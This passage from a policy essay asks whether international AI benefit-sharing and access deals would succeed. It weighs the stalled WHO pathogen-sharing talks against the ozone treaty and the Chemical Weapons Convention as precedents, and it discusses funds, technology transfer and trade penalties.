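The Montreal Protocol is an exception, since it took effect only about four months after its parent treaty. An AI deal could be another, because the product already exists. Nobody can say in advance what vaccine a new virus will need or how many doses a factory will make, but a supplier of hosted AI can specify when it signs a price, a share of computing capacity and a maximum delay behind its best model. If governments put off those terms anyway, recipients should suspect that the supplier is unwilling to commit.

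Recipients are also likely to ask for technology and for contracts settled in advance. Health Policy Watch's *An equitable pandemic agreement is a global public good* makes this case for medicines, citing the long wait for HIV drugs in poorer countries. It calls for licences negotiated before an emergency, the transfer of know-how, and annual contributions from manufacturers, so that countries need not wait for donations.

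Similar demands have already appeared in AI. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer, and measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. These aims can conflict, because once a country learns to train advanced models, others may need to offer it benefits in exchange for restraint too. Suppliers will therefore have a better reason than drug companies have had to resist transferring technology, and they will resist it more.

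Some recipients might not insist on technology. A government that mainly wants to use foreign models, as most European governments have so far, could be content with reliable access. Countries that a supplier has already let down are more likely to insist on technology.

Smaller deals will probably come first and give recipients weaker guarantees. The American health agreements and the AI access schemes of 2026 both took months rather than years, and neither gave recipients much protection against a change in US policy. Dennis and colleagues think sharing access to AI could be relatively feasible, provided someone guards against misuse.

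Small pathogen deals weaken the large one by giving companies another way to obtain a virus, but small AI deals need not weaken a universal treaty. If three or four states host everyone who could release a dangerous model, a few bilateral deals could achieve most of what such a treaty would. Their guarantees could also be stronger than those in the pathogen deals, because each state could resume publishing if the supplier defaulted. The prediction of weak benefits is therefore less certain than the prediction of speed.

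Finally, a voluntary fund would probably stay small, as the almost empty Cali Fund has. Dennis and colleagues describe proposals for a global fund or an "AI Growth Bond" that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. This would be an improvement because the fund would not depend on new donations every year. But raising $100 million a year from shares that pay a 1% dividend would first require someone to provide $10 billion, and fast-growing companies often pay no dividend. Belfield mentions another French proposal, a "1% AI" solidarity mechanism to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. Its success would depend heavily on whether governments made the payment compulsory.

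AI companies may be more generous with access than with money. Letting a hospital use spare computing capacity costs a developer much less than the list price, and the hospital may become a customer. A fund that collected access instead of cash could therefore grow faster than the Cali Fund. But it would receive what companies could most easily spare, and they would have less to spare when demand was high.

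### Objections to using this precedent

The pathogen talks are not over. If governments finish the annex on time, as the WHO says they still intend to, and companies sign contracts for a fifth of their production, the talks could look slow but worthwhile. That would undermine a prediction that deferred guarantees never arrive. But the talks would still have taken as long as they did, and only an emergency could show whether companies would deliver.

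The delayed talks could also fail. In Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026), one of the treaty's architects warned about the consequences of further delay. Chatham House's *The Pandemic Agreement may weaken, rather than strengthen multilateralism* (2025) had earlier suggested that the treaty might become a cautionary tale. Anyone who cites the talks as evidence about AI may need to revise their conclusions in either direction next May.

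Another objection is that a critic of AI deals can choose the pathogen talks because they have gone badly, while a supporter can choose the ozone treaty. The choice of precedent does affect the conclusion. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars draw on the bodies that govern nuclear energy, aviation, climate science and particle physics, among others. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) draws on trade, aviation and shipping. Wasil and colleagues chose five security agreements, none of which involves sharing pathogens.

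One of those five, the Chemical Weapons Convention, counts against the expectation that broad treaties will fail. It has 193 members, requires them to destroy their stocks and accept inspections, and offers them help with the peaceful uses of chemistry. It has not prevented every breach, since Syria used chemical weapons and did not fully cooperate with inspectors. But it is closer to the AI deal than the PABS system is, because it is a nearly universal treaty that requires restraint and offers benefits. Villalobos and Maas complain that many proposals for AI institutions rely on rather light analogies, and the same complaint would apply to a case against AI deals that rested on pathogens alone.

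The PABS talks are fairly typical of access and benefit-sharing negotiations. *The Lima standoff and the rise of “biodiversity cartels”*, an opinion piece in Down To Earth, describes a similar deadlock over the treaty on crop genetic resources. Richer countries wanted to extend the treaty from a list of crops to all plant genetic resources, and poorer countries refused without a guarantee of mandatory payments. The two sides also disagreed over sequence data, as they did in the PABS talks. The similarity makes it less likely that the pathogen talks stalled because of a few difficult negotiators or some peculiarity of the WHO, but it does not show that a treaty about restraint would stall in the same way.

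The pandemic talks give little support to the hope that governments would move faster on AI if they were frightened enough. The talks began during the worst pandemic in a century, yet by 2025 Chatham House was listing "post-crisis fatigue" among the reasons for their difficulties, alongside national self-interest and geopolitical rivalry. A crisis seems to help most when negotiators have a text ready before the alarm fades. AI might differ if incidents kept occurring and getting worse, since governments would then be less likely to lose interest. But a frightened government may also decide to speed up its own AI development or keep its best models for itself.

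A penalty for staying out could change the outcome more reliably. Villalobos and Maas suggest that an AI treaty could make access to members' markets depend on meeting safety standards, and reserve some AI benefits for states that keep the treaty's rules. The ozone treaty's trade ban is a good precedent. AI suppliers are better placed to copy it than vaccine makers are, because a few countries control most of the advanced chips and the best hosted models, and most states could lose a lot if those countries excluded them.

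China would be the hardest case, because it has strong models of its own and would lose less than most states if it were cut off. The American order of June 2026 has also made the penalty less convincing, because a state has little reason to accept limits on its own AI to keep access it could lose anyway.
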